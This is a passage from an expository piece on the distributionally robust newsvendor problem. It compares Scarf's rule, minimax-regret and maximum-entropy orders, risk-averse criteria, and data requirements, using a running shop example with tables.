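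the maximum over y of (y − q) × [50 × 1,600/(1,600 + (y − 100)²) − 10]

(Demand cannot be negative, which tightens the limit slightly for y below 116. This makes no difference to the answer here.)

Now compare q with a smaller order y. The surplus units cost c_o each unless demand is high enough to sell them, so the regret is

(q − y) × [c_o − (c_u + c_o)·P(D > y)]

The worst case is the smallest possible P(D > y), which for y below the mean is (μ − y)²/(σ² + (μ − y)²). For the shop, the largest regret from ordering too much is

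the maximum over y of (q − y) × [10 − 50 × (100 − y)²/(1,600 + (100 − y)²)]

The first maximum falls as q rises and the second grows, so they cross once. There is no neat formula for the crossing point, but a spreadsheet finds it quickly:

| Order | Largest regret from ordering too little | Largest regret from ordering too much | Worst-case expected cost | Expected cost if demand is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
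| 100 | 660 | 71 | 1,000 | 798 |
| 120 | 303 | 231 | 818 | 596 |
| 123.3 | 262 | 262 | 808 | 580 |
| 130 (Scarf's rule) | 190 | 323 | 800 | 562 |
| 133.7 (normal formula) | 157 | 358 | 802 | 560 |

The minimax-regret order is about 123. Compared with Scarf's order of 130, it cuts the largest regret by a fifth, from 323 to 262, and raises the worst-case cost by only 8. If demand is normal, the minimax-regret order costs 580, about 4% more than the best order, while Scarf's order costs less than 1% more than the best.

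Two different demand patterns limit the order. In one, demand is 145 with probability 0.44 and 65 otherwise, and the shop should have ordered 145. In the other, demand is about 402 roughly once in 58 periods and about 95 otherwise, and the shop should have ordered 95 rather than stocking for the rare large demand. The order is below Scarf's because of the second pattern, which is plausible, since a shop with steady regulars and an occasional bulk buyer would have similar demand.

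The two rules differ less when demand is steadier. For the example with mean 900 and standard deviation 122, Zhu and colleagues calculated a minimax-regret order of 912, with a largest regret of 463. Scarf's order of 915 has a largest regret of 486. They also object to measuring regret in money, because a regret of $100 matters much more when the best possible cost is $200 than when it is $2,000. They prefer to minimise the largest ratio of the seller's cost to the best possible cost. In the example this gives an order of 910, which costs at most about 30% more than the best possible, against 33% for Scarf's. They recommend the ratio mainly when demand varies widely or the best possible cost could be either very small or very large.

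### What each further fact is worth

Perakis and Roels worked through eight kinds of knowledge, including ranges, means, variances and facts about shape, such as whether demand is symmetric around its mean or has a single peak. The balancing condition gives the shop these orders, with demand never negative in any row:

| What the shop knows | Order with lowest worst-case cost | Its largest regret | Minimax-regret order | Its largest regret |
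|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 40 to 200 | 168 | 1,280 | 168 | 1,280 |
| Mean 100 | 0 | 4,000 | 125 | 1,250 |
| Mean 100, range 40 to 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 147 | 467 |
| Mean 100, symmetric | 200 | 1,000 | 160 | 600 |
| Mean 100, symmetric, single peak | 160 | 600 | 120 | 200 |
| Mean 100, standard deviation 40 | 130 | 323 | 123 | 262 |

The worst-case cost rule is least useful in the second row, where the shop knows only the mean. Demand could then be zero almost always and enormous very rarely, so any stock would almost certainly go to waste while nearly all of the demand went unserved. The rule therefore orders nothing. This is a poor choice for a product with a margin of 40 on a cost of 10. Demand could equally be a steady 100, in which case ordering nothing would lead to high regret.

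Knowing that demand has a single-peaked, symmetric distribution helps this shop more than knowing the standard deviation, since it reduces the largest regret to 200 rather than 262. Such figures help a seller decide what to find out next. Roels (2006), in *Information and decentralization in inventory, supply chain, and transportation systems*, calculates the maximum value of each additional piece of information. However, a buyer who assumes symmetry for a product whose demand has a long right tail unknowingly excludes the true distribution from the ambiguity set.

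These conditions can be tricky to solve. Before Perakis and Roels's paper appeared in a journal, Zhu and colleagues reported that the published solution for a known mean and range was incomplete, and they completed it.

Perakis and Roels also recommend the shortcut of ordering as if demand followed the maximum-entropy distribution for the known facts. That distribution is uniform if the seller knows a range, exponential if it knows the mean of a non-negative demand, and normal if it knows the mean and variance. They found that these orders do well on regret. For the shop, the uniform order of 168 is exactly the minimax-regret order. The exponential order is 161, and its largest regret is about 1,610, against a minimum of 1,250. The normal order's largest regret is 358, against a minimum of 262. At this critical ratio the shortcut is a reasonable but not close approximation.

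Chen and Xie tested some of the rules on simulated demand, uniform between 0 and 300, with a price of 12 and a unit cost of 3, 6 or 9. For this demand, the rule for a known range is the best possible if the range is correct. A range taken from a short record is usually too narrow. When Chen and Xie used the smallest and largest of five observations as the range, the rule earned 97% of the best profit at the lowest cost but only 67% at the highest. With fifteen observations, it earned at least 95% at every cost.

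Their results for exponential demand with a mean of 150 are less reliable. They report that the rule for a known mean earns only 84% of the best profit when the unit cost is 3. An order of 112.5 would earn 84%, but the order that balances the two regrets is 150, which earns 95%.

### A test on random distributions

A worst-case guarantee does not measure how well a rule does in ordinary conditions. Andersson and colleagues tried to measure this by drawing demand distributions at random and averaging the results for Scarf's rule, the minimax-regret order and the maximum-entropy order. They based the last on the maximum-entropy distribution among non-negative demands, which looks like a normal curve cut off at zero. It is very close to the normal when σ is small relative to μ, but far from it when σ is as large as μ.

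For each distribution, they drew ten demand levels uniformly from 0 to 300 and ten weights uniformly from 0 to 1, then scaled the weights to sum to one. They gave each rule only the distribution's exact mean and standard deviation. They measured how much expected profit the rule lost compared with the best order, and repeated this for 100,000 distributions at each of three critical ratios. In the table, the two unit costs add up to 1. The percentile columns show the loss that a rule exceeded in only 5% or 1% of the draws.

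| Critical ratio | Rule | Average loss | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (average best profit 66.17) | Scarf's rule | 1.14 | 3.27 | 4.37 |
| | Minimax regret | 2.13 | 5.21 | 6.65 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 1.45 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 (average best profit 28.23) | Scarf's rule | 1.01 | 3.14 | 4.93 |
| | Minimax regret | 0.93 | 2.87 | 4.23 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.72 | 2.21 | 3.23 |
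| 0.2 (average best profit 6.13) | Scarf's rule | 2.55 | 6.82 | 8.44 |
| | Minimax regret | 1.90 | 4.76 | 6.20 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.51 | 1.53 | 2.19 |

Maximum entropy lost the least profit in every comparison, even among the worst 1% of draws. The choice of rule mattered little at a critical ratio of 0.8, where Scarf's rule lost under 2% of the best profit. At 0.2, Scarf's rule lost 42% and maximum entropy lost 8%.

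They then kept only the distributions with a standard deviation of at least half the mean. At a critical ratio of 0.2, the average best profit was 5.54, and Scarf's rule lost all of it because it never bought any stock. The rule orders nothing when the critical ratio is at or below σ²/(μ² + σ²), which is at least 0.2 when σ/μ is 0.5 or more. Minimax regret lost 3.51 and maximum entropy lost 0.73.

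Andersson and colleagues also give an example with sales data. A product costs 7, sells for 11 and has a salvage value of 1, so the critical ratio is 0.4. The seller sees ten past demands: 29, 108, 150, 23, 111, 27, 112, 82, 66 and 46. Their mean is 75.4 and their standard deviation 44.06. Unknown to the seller, the true distribution runs from 0 to 200, with low demand more likely than high. The paper gives these orders and expected profits:

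- Scarf's rule: an order of 73.4, earning 57.1
- Minimax regret: an order of 71.1, earning 61.6
- Maximum entropy: an order of 60.1, earning 77.9

The first two orders appear to be miscalculated. Scarf's formula with this mean and standard deviation gives 66.4, and the balancing condition gives about 65.8. Those orders would earn 69.5 and 70.5. Maximum entropy still comes first, but by about 8 instead of 16 to 21. The best possible order, 45, would have earned 86.

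The reported average profits over 1,000 repetitions, each with a fresh sample of ten, were 53.2 for Scarf's rule, 73.8 for minimax regret and 76.6 for maximum entropy. The low average for Scarf's rule is probably due partly to samples in which it ordered nothing. At these prices, it orders nothing when the estimated σ/μ exceeds 0.82. The true ratio is 0.71, so the estimate from a sample of ten will sometimes exceed that cutoff. Minimax regret has no such cutoff, and its average profit here was within 4% of that for maximum entropy.

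### What the test assumes

The results depend on how the researchers drew the distributions. Ten demand levels spread evenly over a bounded range, with weights of similar size, usually give a broad distribution with no long tail, which uniform demand approximates fairly well. If demand in the running example is uniform, the minimax-regret order of 123 costs 60 more than the best order, Scarf's order costs 24 more, and the normal formula's order costs 11 more. These extra costs have the same ranking, and much the same proportions, as in the test at a critical ratio of 0.8.

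The ranking changes when demand is right-skewed. For lognormal demand, Scarf's order is almost optimal, and the other two each cost about 4 more. For the steady regulars and rare bulk buyer described above, the minimax-regret order has the smallest regret, at 262, and the normal formula's order has the largest, at about 356. The sampling scheme would practically never produce this last distribution, because one demand level would need 98% of the weight.

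Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that any way of drawing distributions is subjective, and that one could choose a scheme under which Scarf's rule always performs best. They defend theirs as fair because it doesn't obviously favour any rule. They also tried mixtures of two normal distributions, modelled on a newspaper seller whose regular customers are joined by others on days with big news. Maximum entropy again had the smallest losses, except at critical ratios near 0.55. When they instead gave each maximum-entropy order its own least favourable distribution, Scarf's rule did better, as it must, though usually by a moderate amount.

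If all the distributions that might be drawn in the test have the same mean and standard deviation, and the seller knows how likely each one is, the seller can average them into a single distribution. The critical-ratio order for that distribution has the highest average profit of any rule that uses only the mean and standard deviation. A seller who believed in a particular sampling scheme would therefore have no use for any of the three rules. The test is evidence only about products whose demand resembles the draws, so a seller with no view about which distributions are likely can't use it to choose a rule.

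In practice, most sellers have some idea of the shape of demand. A seller who expects broad, bounded demand has good reason to prefer the maximum-entropy order, while one who suspects rare large orders should give regret more weight. Scarf's rule looks weakest at low critical ratios, mainly because it stops ordering too soon as the ratio falls.

### Sellers who dislike risk

All of these rules average profit over good and bad periods. A seller who could not survive a bad season may want protection against low profits as well as against not knowing the distribution. Du and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2014, provide this with their penalty of λ times the standard deviation of profit. (This λ has nothing to do with the Hurwicz λ.) With unsold goods worth nothing, their order is

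q = μ + σ·(1 − 2c/p)/√(λ² + 4(c/p)(1 − c/p))

as long as it is worth ordering at all. When λ is zero this is Scarf's rule. The penalty's pull towards average demand seems natural if Scarf's order is above the mean. If the product is expensive, however, Scarf's order is below the mean and a more nervous seller buys more. With a unit cost of 35 instead of 10, the shop's order rises from 82.5 to 84 as λ goes from 0 to 0.4, and then drops to zero once λ passes 0.47.

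Measuring risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR) leads to the opposite advice. CVaR is the average profit over the worst share of outcomes, say the worst 80%. In *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025) restate an earlier result by Natarajan and colleagues that the order under CVaR follows Scarf's rule with the critical ratio multiplied by that share. A more cautious seller uses a smaller share, which lowers the ratio, and so always orders less.

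Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the standard deviation, which penalises unusually good profits as much as bad ones. In their framework the seller instead recalculates average profit with extra weight on the bad outcomes. CVaR is one way of doing this. Another is to subtract a multiple, a, of profit's average distance from its median. They derive the best order for any such weighting, and the shop's orders come out as follows:

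| Seller's criterion | Order at a unit cost of 10 | Order at a unit cost of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit (Scarf's rule) | 130 | 82.5 |
| Standard deviation penalty, λ = 0.4 | 127 | 84 |
| CVaR, worst 80% of outcomes | 112 | 76 |
| Distance-from-median penalty, a = 0.3 | 132 | 74 |

The penalties are not equally strong, so only the direction of each change matters. With the median-based penalty, the cautious shop orders less when stock is expensive and only about 2 units more when it is cheap, and this increase reverses once a is large enough. Li and colleagues argue that ordering more is rational because cheap extra stock is a hedge against lost sales. According to the earlier work they cite, more risk aversion always means a smaller order when the seller knows the distribution.

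Their framework also gives a simple test for whether to order at all. In the distribution that leads Scarf's rule to an order of zero, the shop's demand is positive with probability 0.862. A cautious seller lowers this probability, and should buy only if the lowered probability exceeds the ratio of cost to price, which is 0.2 for the shop. Under CVaR, the shop would stop ordering only if it considered no more than the worst 17% of outcomes.

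## Using other facts about demand: the general distributionally robust method

Scarf's rule suits a seller who knows a mean and a standard deviation. Other sellers know other things, for example that demand is skewed, that it cannot exceed the size of a venue, or that two products sell out in the same weeks. Distributionally robust optimisation treats all of these cases in the same way. Whatever facts define the ambiguity set, the seller chooses the order q that minimises

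the maximum, over all distributions F in the set, of the expected cost of q under F

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann report that most researchers regard Scarf's 1958 paper as the first work in the field. The same formulation applies to investment portfolios, power systems and health care, with a different cost function replacing the newsvendor's.

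Two older methods are special cases. If the set contains a single distribution, the maximum disappears and the problem becomes a stochastic programme, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955. If the seller knows only a range, the worst case puts all the probability on one level of demand, so probabilities no longer matter. This is classical robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, and it gave the shop its order of 168 for a range of 40 to 200. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a stochastic programme can be sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution, while robust optimisation treats every value in the range alike and can be too cautious. Each fact the seller adds to a range shrinks the set and moves the problem towards the stochastic case.

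### Finding the worst case

Choosing q is easy once the seller can calculate the worst-case cost of any given order. That calculation looks hard because the set contains infinitely many distributions, but it has a simple structure. Fix the order at 130 and treat the probability of each demand level as an unknown. Expected cost is a weighted sum of these unknowns, and so is each fact that the shop knows:

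- the probabilities add up to 1
- demand, weighted by probability, adds up to 100
- squared demand, weighted by probability, adds up to 11,600, which is 100² + 40²

Maximising a weighted sum under such conditions is a linear programme, although this one has an unknown for every possible level of demand.

Every linear programme has a partner, called its dual, which approaches the same answer from the other side. Here the dual looks for a function of demand that never falls below the cost and whose average follows from the known facts. For a known mean and standard deviation, these functions are the parabolas

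h(D) = a + b·D + e·D²

Since h is never below the cost, the expected cost can't exceed the average of h, which is a + 100b + 11,600e for every distribution in the set. The dual problem is to find the a, b and e that minimise this average.

The cost of ordering 130 is 10 × (130 − D) when demand is below 130 and 40 × (D − 130) when it is above. The best parabola is

h(D) = 400 + (D − 100)²/4

Subtracting the cost from the parabola h leaves (D − 80)²/4 below 130 and (D − 180)²/4 above it. Neither can be negative, so h is never below the cost, and it touches the cost at 80 and 180. The average of h is 400 + 1,600/4 = 800, the worst-case cost from Scarf's rule.

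The points where h touches the cost are also the two levels of Scarf's least favourable demand. A distribution can reach the bound only if all its probability lies where h equals the cost, because h is strictly larger everywhere else. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, use this property to construct worst cases by first finding the lowest function and then placing probability on the points it touches. They also cite a theorem that some worst-case distribution needs no more points than there are conditions (three here), which is why worst cases often look artificial.

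The parabola lies above the cost at every level of demand, so it still limits the average cost when the shop has the mean or standard deviation wrong. Suppose the mean is really 85 and the standard deviation is still 40. The average of (D − 100)² is then 1,600 + 225 = 1,825, and an order of 130 costs at most 856 on average. If the mean is right but the standard deviation is 50, the limit is 1,025. At Scarf's order, the lowest point of the parabola is always at the assumed mean, so a small error in the mean barely changes the limit, while an error of the same size in the standard deviation changes it much more.

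### Mean absolute deviation

The standard deviation is based on squared distances from the mean, so a few days of unusual demand can dominate it. The mean absolute deviation, the average distance between demand and its mean, is less sensitive to such days. For normal demand with a standard deviation of 40, it is about 32.

When the shop knows this figure instead of the standard deviation, the dual can use any pair of straight lines that meet at the mean. The cost of ordering 100 units is such a function, so its expected value is the same under every distribution in the set. On average the shop has 16 missed sales and 16 leftovers, which together cost 800. For an order of 130, the cost bends at 130, but the dual function must bend at 100 and never fall below the cost. The lowest such function has an expected value of 1,100. The 30 extra units don't help in the worst case because the set allows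 a tiny chance of enormous demand.

The order with the lowest worst-case cost is therefore 100, however expensive a missed sale becomes. *Robust Optimization Approaches in Inventory Management* credits the closed-form order for these facts to Ben-Tal and Hochman (1976). If demand also has a known upper limit, the best order depends on costs again, but it changes only in jumps. If demand cannot exceed 200, the shop should order 100 for critical ratios between 0.16 and 0.84, and 200 for higher ratios.

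Ben-Tal and Hochman also used these facts to find every order that could be the best one. Write m for the mean absolute deviation. The best order for any distribution in the set lies between

μ − m/(2η) and μ + m/(2(1 − η))

unless η is very low. For the shop this means between 80 and 180. (These are the two levels in Scarf's least favourable demand, which itself has a mean absolute deviation of 32.) The interval is too wide to settle an order, but it shows what the shop can rule out.

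Roos and colleagues extend the interval to demand with a known upper limit. In their example, mean demand is 5 and the mean absolute deviation is 1.5. At a critical ratio of 0.5, the interval is 3.5 to 6.5 with or without a limit. At 0.99, it runs from 4.24 to 80 without a limit and from 5.83 to 10 if demand cannot exceed 10. Knowing an upper limit therefore narrows the interval most for products with a high margin. If the shop knew that demand could not exceed 150, its interval would be 109 to 150, and ordering average demand would be wrong under every distribution in the set.

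### Skewed demand

The standard deviation gives the same weight to demand above the mean as to demand below it. Natarajan, Sim and Uichanco (2018), in *Asymmetry and Ambiguity in Newsvendor Models*, split the variance into two semivariances, one from demand above the mean and one from demand below it. If the shop's demand is lognormal, about 1,041 of its variance of 1,600 comes from above the mean and 559 from below.

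The dual can now use a function that curves differently on each side of the mean. For an order above the mean, the lowest such function for unmet demand is zero below the mean and half a parabola above it:

max(D − q, 0) ≤ max(D − μ, 0)² / (4(q − μ))

Averaging both sides limits expected unmet demand to V/(4(q − μ)), where V is the upper semivariance. Putting this limit into the cost and minimising over q gives

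q = μ + ½·√(V/(1 − η))

The formula applies when low demand accounts for at least a share 1 − η of the variance and the order is small enough that the least favourable demand need not fall below zero. Natarajan and colleagues give closed-form solutions for the general problem.

For the lognormal shop, the order is 136 and its worst-case expected cost is 722 instead of 800. The table compares orders at higher critical ratios, which would apply if missed sales cost the shop more.

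| Critical ratio | Best order if demand is lognormal | Scarf's order | Order using semivariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 128 | 130 | 136 |
| 0.9 | 152 | 153 | 151 |
| 0.95 | 175 | 183 | 172 |
| 0.99 | 228 | 297 | 262 |
| 0.999 | 305 | 732 | 607 |

At a ratio of 0.8, using the semivariance makes the order slightly worse. If demand is lognormal, the semivariance order of 136 units costs 628, while Scarf's order of 130 costs 621. At 0.99, Scarf's order costs 25% more than the best one, and the semivariance order costs 8% more. *Robust Optimization Approaches in Inventory Management* reports the same advantage in the simulations of Natarajan and colleagues, where using semivariances greatly reduced regret for exponential and lognormal demand. At 0.999, both orders are far too large.

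### Symmetry, a single peak and a known range

If demand is symmetric, 100 + y is as likely as 100 − y, so the function in the dual only has to lie above the average of the costs at these two demands, for each y. For the shop, this gives the same answer as knowing that the two semivariances are equal. The order is 132, with a worst-case cost of 632. In the worst case, demand is 37 or 163 with probability 0.2 each, and 100 with probability 0.6.

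Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions*, solve the case of demand with a single peak as part of a study of levees. The height of a levee plays the part of the order, and water that flows over the top plays the part of unmet demand. In newsvendor terms, with k = 1 − η, their formula is

q = μ + σ·(4 − 9k)/(3√(k(8 − 9k)))

for critical ratios above 5/9. The shop should order 126, at a worst-case cost of 742. In the least favourable case, demand is 78 with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes any value between 78 and 222 with equal likelihood.

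The next table collects the results for the shop. Every row assumes a mean of 100.

| What else the shop knows | Order | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation 32 | 100 | 800 |
| Standard deviation 40 | 130 | 800 |
| Standard deviation 40, single peak | 126 | 742 |
| Standard deviation 40, semivariances 1,041 and 559 | 136 | 722 |
| Standard deviation 40, symmetric | 132 | 632 |
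| Standard deviation 40, symmetric with a single peak | 130 | 596 |
| Standard deviation 40, normal | 134 | 560 |

Once the shop knows the standard deviation, further facts about demand change the order by only a few units, but they lower the worst-case cost by up to 30%. At this critical ratio, these facts matter more for deciding whether to stock the product than for deciding how much to buy.

Knowing the range of demand as well as its mean and variance is useful mainly at extreme critical ratios. *Adjusted Distributionally Robust Bounds on Expected Loss Functions* (Merzifonluoğlu and Geunes, 2022) collects the formulas for this case. If the shop's demand stays between 40 and 200, Scarf's order remains correct for ratios from 0.31 to 0.86. The shop should order 40 at lower ratios and 200 at higher ones. At a ratio of 0.9, learning that demand cannot exceed 200 raises the order from 153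 to 200, because an order of 200 now rules out missed sales and costs exactly 1,000 on average, while an order of 153 could cost 1,177 on average.

To avoid two-point worst cases, Merzifonluoğlu and Geunes propose a smaller set of distributions, the mixtures of standard continuous ones. The expected cost under a mixture is an average of the costs under its components, so the worst case is always a single component. If the shop allows only the normal, uniform and lognormal distributions as components, the worst case is the lognormal, and the shop orders 128 at a worst-case cost of 620. The calculation is easy, but the shop again relies on a list of distribution shapes, and true demand may not match any of them.

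### Higher moments

The seller may also know the average of D³, D⁴ or higher powers. The dual is then an optimisation over polynomials of higher degree, and simple formulas are no longer available. Das and colleagues describe attempts with three and four moments that produced expressions containing the roots of cubic and quartic equations.

Computers can solve these cases by extending the argument used for the parabola, where h lay above the cost because the difference was a perfect square on each side of the order. Any polynomial in one variable that is never negative is a sum of squares, and semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation in which the unknowns are matrices, can search through all such sums efficiently. Bertsimas and Popescu, and separately Lasserre, used it to compute worst cases for any number of moments, and Popescu added conditions for symmetry and a single peak. As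 a rough guide, a seller can use a formula for a range, a mean, a mean absolute deviation, a variance or semivariances, but needs a solver for higher moments and for most combinations of moments with shape.

Knowing another moment of demand does not always reduce the worst-case cost. Skewness, which depends on the third moment, is 1.5 for Scarf's least favourable demand of 80 or 180. Suppose the shop learns that its demand has a skewness of 2. Adding a tiny probability of an extremely large demand to Scarf's distribution can raise its skewness to 2 while hardly changing the mean or variance. The worst-case cost can therefore still come arbitrarily close to 800, and the order stays at 130. Li, Peng and colleagues found the same in their flood study, where adding skewness to the mean, variance and single peak left the worst case unchanged.

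### Ambiguity as a form of risk aversion

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, so that a seller can compare one uncertain cost with another. The worst-case expected cost over an ambiguity set is one such measure. It has four properties that together make a measure coherent:

- If one cost is at least as high as another in every outcome, its number is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to its number.
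- Doubling a cost doubles its number.
- The number for two costs together is no greater than the sum of their separate numbers.

The last property holds because the worst case for the combined cost must use one distribution for both costs, whereas the separate worst cases can use different ones. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath defined coherence in 1999. They also proved a converse, restated by Kuhn and colleagues, that under a mild technical condition every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

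CVaR, the average over the worst share of outcomes, shows how this works. Suppose a seller has ordered 130 and believes that demand is 80 with probability 0.8, which would cost 500, or 180 with probability 0.2, which would cost 2,000. The seller judges the order by its average cost over the worst half of outcomes. That half consists of the whole 0.2 chance of 2,000 and a 0.3 chance of 500, so the average is (400 + 150)/0.5 = 1,100. A second seller cares only about average cost but suspects that any of these probabilities could be up to twice as high. In the worst case, demand is 180 with probability 0.4, and the expected cost is 0.4 × 2,000 + 0.6 × 500 = 1,100. The two sellers will assign the same cost to every order, although the first dislikes risk and the second doubts the probabilities.

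Li and colleagues studied sellers who are cautious about both risk and the unknown demand distribution. If the risk measure is coherent, such a seller orders the same amount as one who averages all outcomes but guards against a larger set of distributions. For example, the shop orders 112 under CVaR over the worst 80% of outcomes. A seller who averages all outcomes would also order 112 if each probability could rise to 1.25 times its value under some distribution with the right mean and standard deviation.

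A penalty on the standard deviation of profit has no such interpretation, because it is not coherent. For example, a free lottery ticket that pays 1,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 300. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of standard deviation, its score is 100 − 120 = −20, so a seller using this criterion would refuse a ticket that cannot lose money.

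Economists have a separate argument for worst-case expectations, based on how people choose. In Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mix, and many prefer the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) developed a theory of choice in which such people maximise their worst-case expected utility. A firm need not choose this way. For a chain with thousands of minor products, a bad month for any one of them matters little, and robust orders will be more cautious than its interests require. But if its estimates all err in the same direction, the losses will not cancel out.

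### Several products

Suppose the shop adds a second product with the same mean and standard deviation of demand and the same price of 50, but a unit cost of 35. Its critical ratio is 0.3, and Scarf's rule gives an order of 82.5. The worst-case costs of the two products are 800 and 917. If the shop knows nothing about how the two demands are related, it can treat the products separately, and the worst-case cost for the pair is the sum, 1,717. Li and colleagues prove that this separation also holds for their risk-averse sellers, because these sellers do worst when all products sell badly at once and nothing they know rules that out.

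A shared budget links the orders for the two products. Ordered separately, they cost 4,189 in total. If the shop can spend only 3,500, it should order as if every unit cost about 19% more, because each unit also uses up part of the limited budget. The critical ratios fall to 0.76 and 0.17, and the orders to about 125 and 64. Most of the cut falls on the expensive product, which uses more of the budget per unit and has a thinner margin. If the budget falls below about 3,270, any further cut comes entirely from that product until the shop stops stocking it.

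Known covariances, which measure how demands move together, make the problem much harder. They matter only when they prevent the separate worst cases from occurring together. In the worst case for the first product, demand is high with probability 0.2, and in the worst case for the second it is high with probability 0.7. Two such demands can have any correlation between −0.76 and 0.33, and a known correlation in that range leaves the orders and the worst-case total unchanged. A correlation outside the range lowers the total. Correlations above 0.33 are common for products that depend on the same weather or season.

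The problem is hard with many products because the function in the dual has to lie above the cost for every combination of products left with too much stock and products left with too little. Twenty products have more than a million such combinations. Hanasusanto and colleagues showed in 2015 that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. *Robust Optimization Approaches in Inventory Management* describes the usual remedy, a smaller semidefinite programme that gives a safe but somewhat pessimistic limit on the cost. Hanasusanto and colleagues also let the distribution be a mixture of several fashion trends, each with its own popular products.

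The problem becomes manageable again if a single shock, such as the business cycle, moves all the demands up or down together. Li, Peng and colleagues study a retailer that knows only the mean and variance of this shock and judges its orders by their average loss in downturns. They prove that when the products have different critical ratios, no single distribution of the shock is the worst case for all of them. The worst-case total is then lower than the sum of the separate worst cases, even though the demands are perfectly correlated.

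Their formulas are easy to apply to the shop's two products if it averages over all shocks instead of only downturns. Demand for both products is then always the same number. The separate worst cases need it to be high 20% and 70% of the time, so one distribution can't satisfy both. The least favourable compromise has three levels:

- 49 with probability 0.3
- 106 with probability 0.5
- 163 with probability 0.2

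The best orders are 134 for the cheap product and 77 for the expensive one, each halfway between two neighbouring levels. The worst-case total is 1,400, 18% less than 1,717. If the products also share a budget, standard solvers can find the orders by solving a convex programme.

Li, Peng and colleagues advise managers to coordinate orders across products instead of setting each one separately. In this example, coordination changes the orders little. If the shop kept its separate orders of 130 and 82.5, the worst-case total would be about 1,426, 2% above the minimum. Nearly all of the fall from 1,717 comes from knowing that the products share a shock.

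## Ordering straight from past demand, and how much of it is enough

The rules so far turn a few facts about demand into an order. A seller with a record of past demand can instead use the empirical order, which is the kth smallest of n past demands, where k is n times the critical ratio, rounded up. With 52 weekly records and a critical ratio of 0.8, k is 41.6 rounded up to 42, so the seller orders the 42nd smallest weekly demand.

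In the ten-observation example above, where η is 0.4, the empirical order is 46 and the best order for the true distribution is about 45. The two were this close by luck, because with that distribution the fourth smallest of ten demands falls anywhere from 16 to 75 in nine samples out of ten. Averaged over many samples, the empirical order earns about 73, against 86 for the best order. The minimax-regret order earns about the same as the empirical order, and the maximum-entropy order earns a little more.

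*Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* simulates an example with less variable demand. Each of 50 daily customers buys with probability 0.5, so mean demand is 25, and with a critical ratio of 0.75 the best order is 27. The ten simulated demands averaged 26.4. The empirical order is 28, which costs 1% more than the best order. A seller who knew that demand was binomial, and estimated only the buying probability, would order 29, which costs 9% more than the best order. The paper's 90% confidence range for the best order is 27 to 31. One sample isn't enough to rank the two methods, but several orders remain plausible even after ten clean observations of fairly steady demand.

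### Guarantees for any distribution

Most guarantees for the empirical order concern relative regret, which is regret divided by the lowest possible expected cost. They make no assumption about the shape of the demand distribution, but they do assume that past demands are complete, independent, and drawn from the same distribution as future demand. These assumptions fail when stockouts hide demand or when demand changes over time.

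Levi, Roundy and Shmoys gave the first such guarantee for this problem in 2007. As Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, restate it, relative regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ 9·ln(2/δ) / (2ε²·min(η, 1 − η)²)

For the shop to be 95% sure of coming within 10% of the best cost, it would need about 41,500 records, or 800 years of weekly sales. In 2015 Levi, Perakis and Uichanco removed the square on min(η, 1 − η) in exchange for a larger constant:

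n ≥ (18 + 8ε)·ln(2/δ) / (ε²·min(η, 1 − η))

The shop's requirement falls only to about 34,700, but at a critical ratio of 0.99 the requirement falls from 16.6 million to 690,000. Kumar and Mouchtaki credit Cheung and Simchi-Levi (2019) with matching lower bounds, so the newer formula has the best possible dependence on ε, δ and η.

The constants were still far too large. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, calculated the exact worst case instead of bounding it. They averaged relative regret over all the records a distribution might produce, then found the distribution with the highest average. Chen and Ma later shortened the argument, which works one unit of stock at a time.

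Take one unit, say the 90th, and let p be the probability that demand does not reach it. If p is below η, the shop should stock the unit, and it then pays c_o·p on average for the times the unit stays on the shelf. Leaving the unit out costs (c_u + c_o)·(η − p) more. The empirical order makes this mistake when at least k of the past demands fell short of the unit, so the average extra cost, relative to the best cost, is

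P(at least k past demands fell short) × (η − p) / ((1 − η)·p)

If p is above η, the shop should leave the unit out, and the mistake is to stock it. The average relative cost of that mistake is

P(fewer than k past demands fell short) × (p − η) / (η·(1 − p))

Total regret is the sum of the extra costs over all units, and the best possible cost is also a sum over units, so their ratio is never larger than the largest ratio for a single unit. The worst case therefore has the same p for every unit, so demand is either zero or one fixed level.

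For the shop with ten records, the worst probability p of zero demand is about 0.65, with demand of 100 otherwise. The best order is then 100, at an expected cost of 650. But in 26% of samples, at least eight of the ten records are zero, so the shop orders nothing, at an expected cost of 1,400. Averaged over all samples, the extra cost is 196, or 30% of the best order's cost, and no other distribution gives a higher percentage. Heavy-tailed demand is no worse by this measure because it also raises the cost of the best order.

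The table shows how many records guarantee a given average relative regret. The last two columns are for the best possible rule, described below.

| Critical ratio | 20%, empirical order | 10%, empirical order | 5%, empirical order | 10%, best rule | 5%, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 | 31 | 84 | 21 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 41 | 116 | 28 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 71 | 210 | 50 | 161 |

Besbes and Mouchtaki also converted the 2015 bound into a limit on average regret. By that calculation the shop would need 14,881 records to meet the 10% target, not 41. Chen and Ma object that the proof of the 2015 bound covers only values of ε up to 1, so the conversion isn't strictly valid, but the gap is too large for this to matter.

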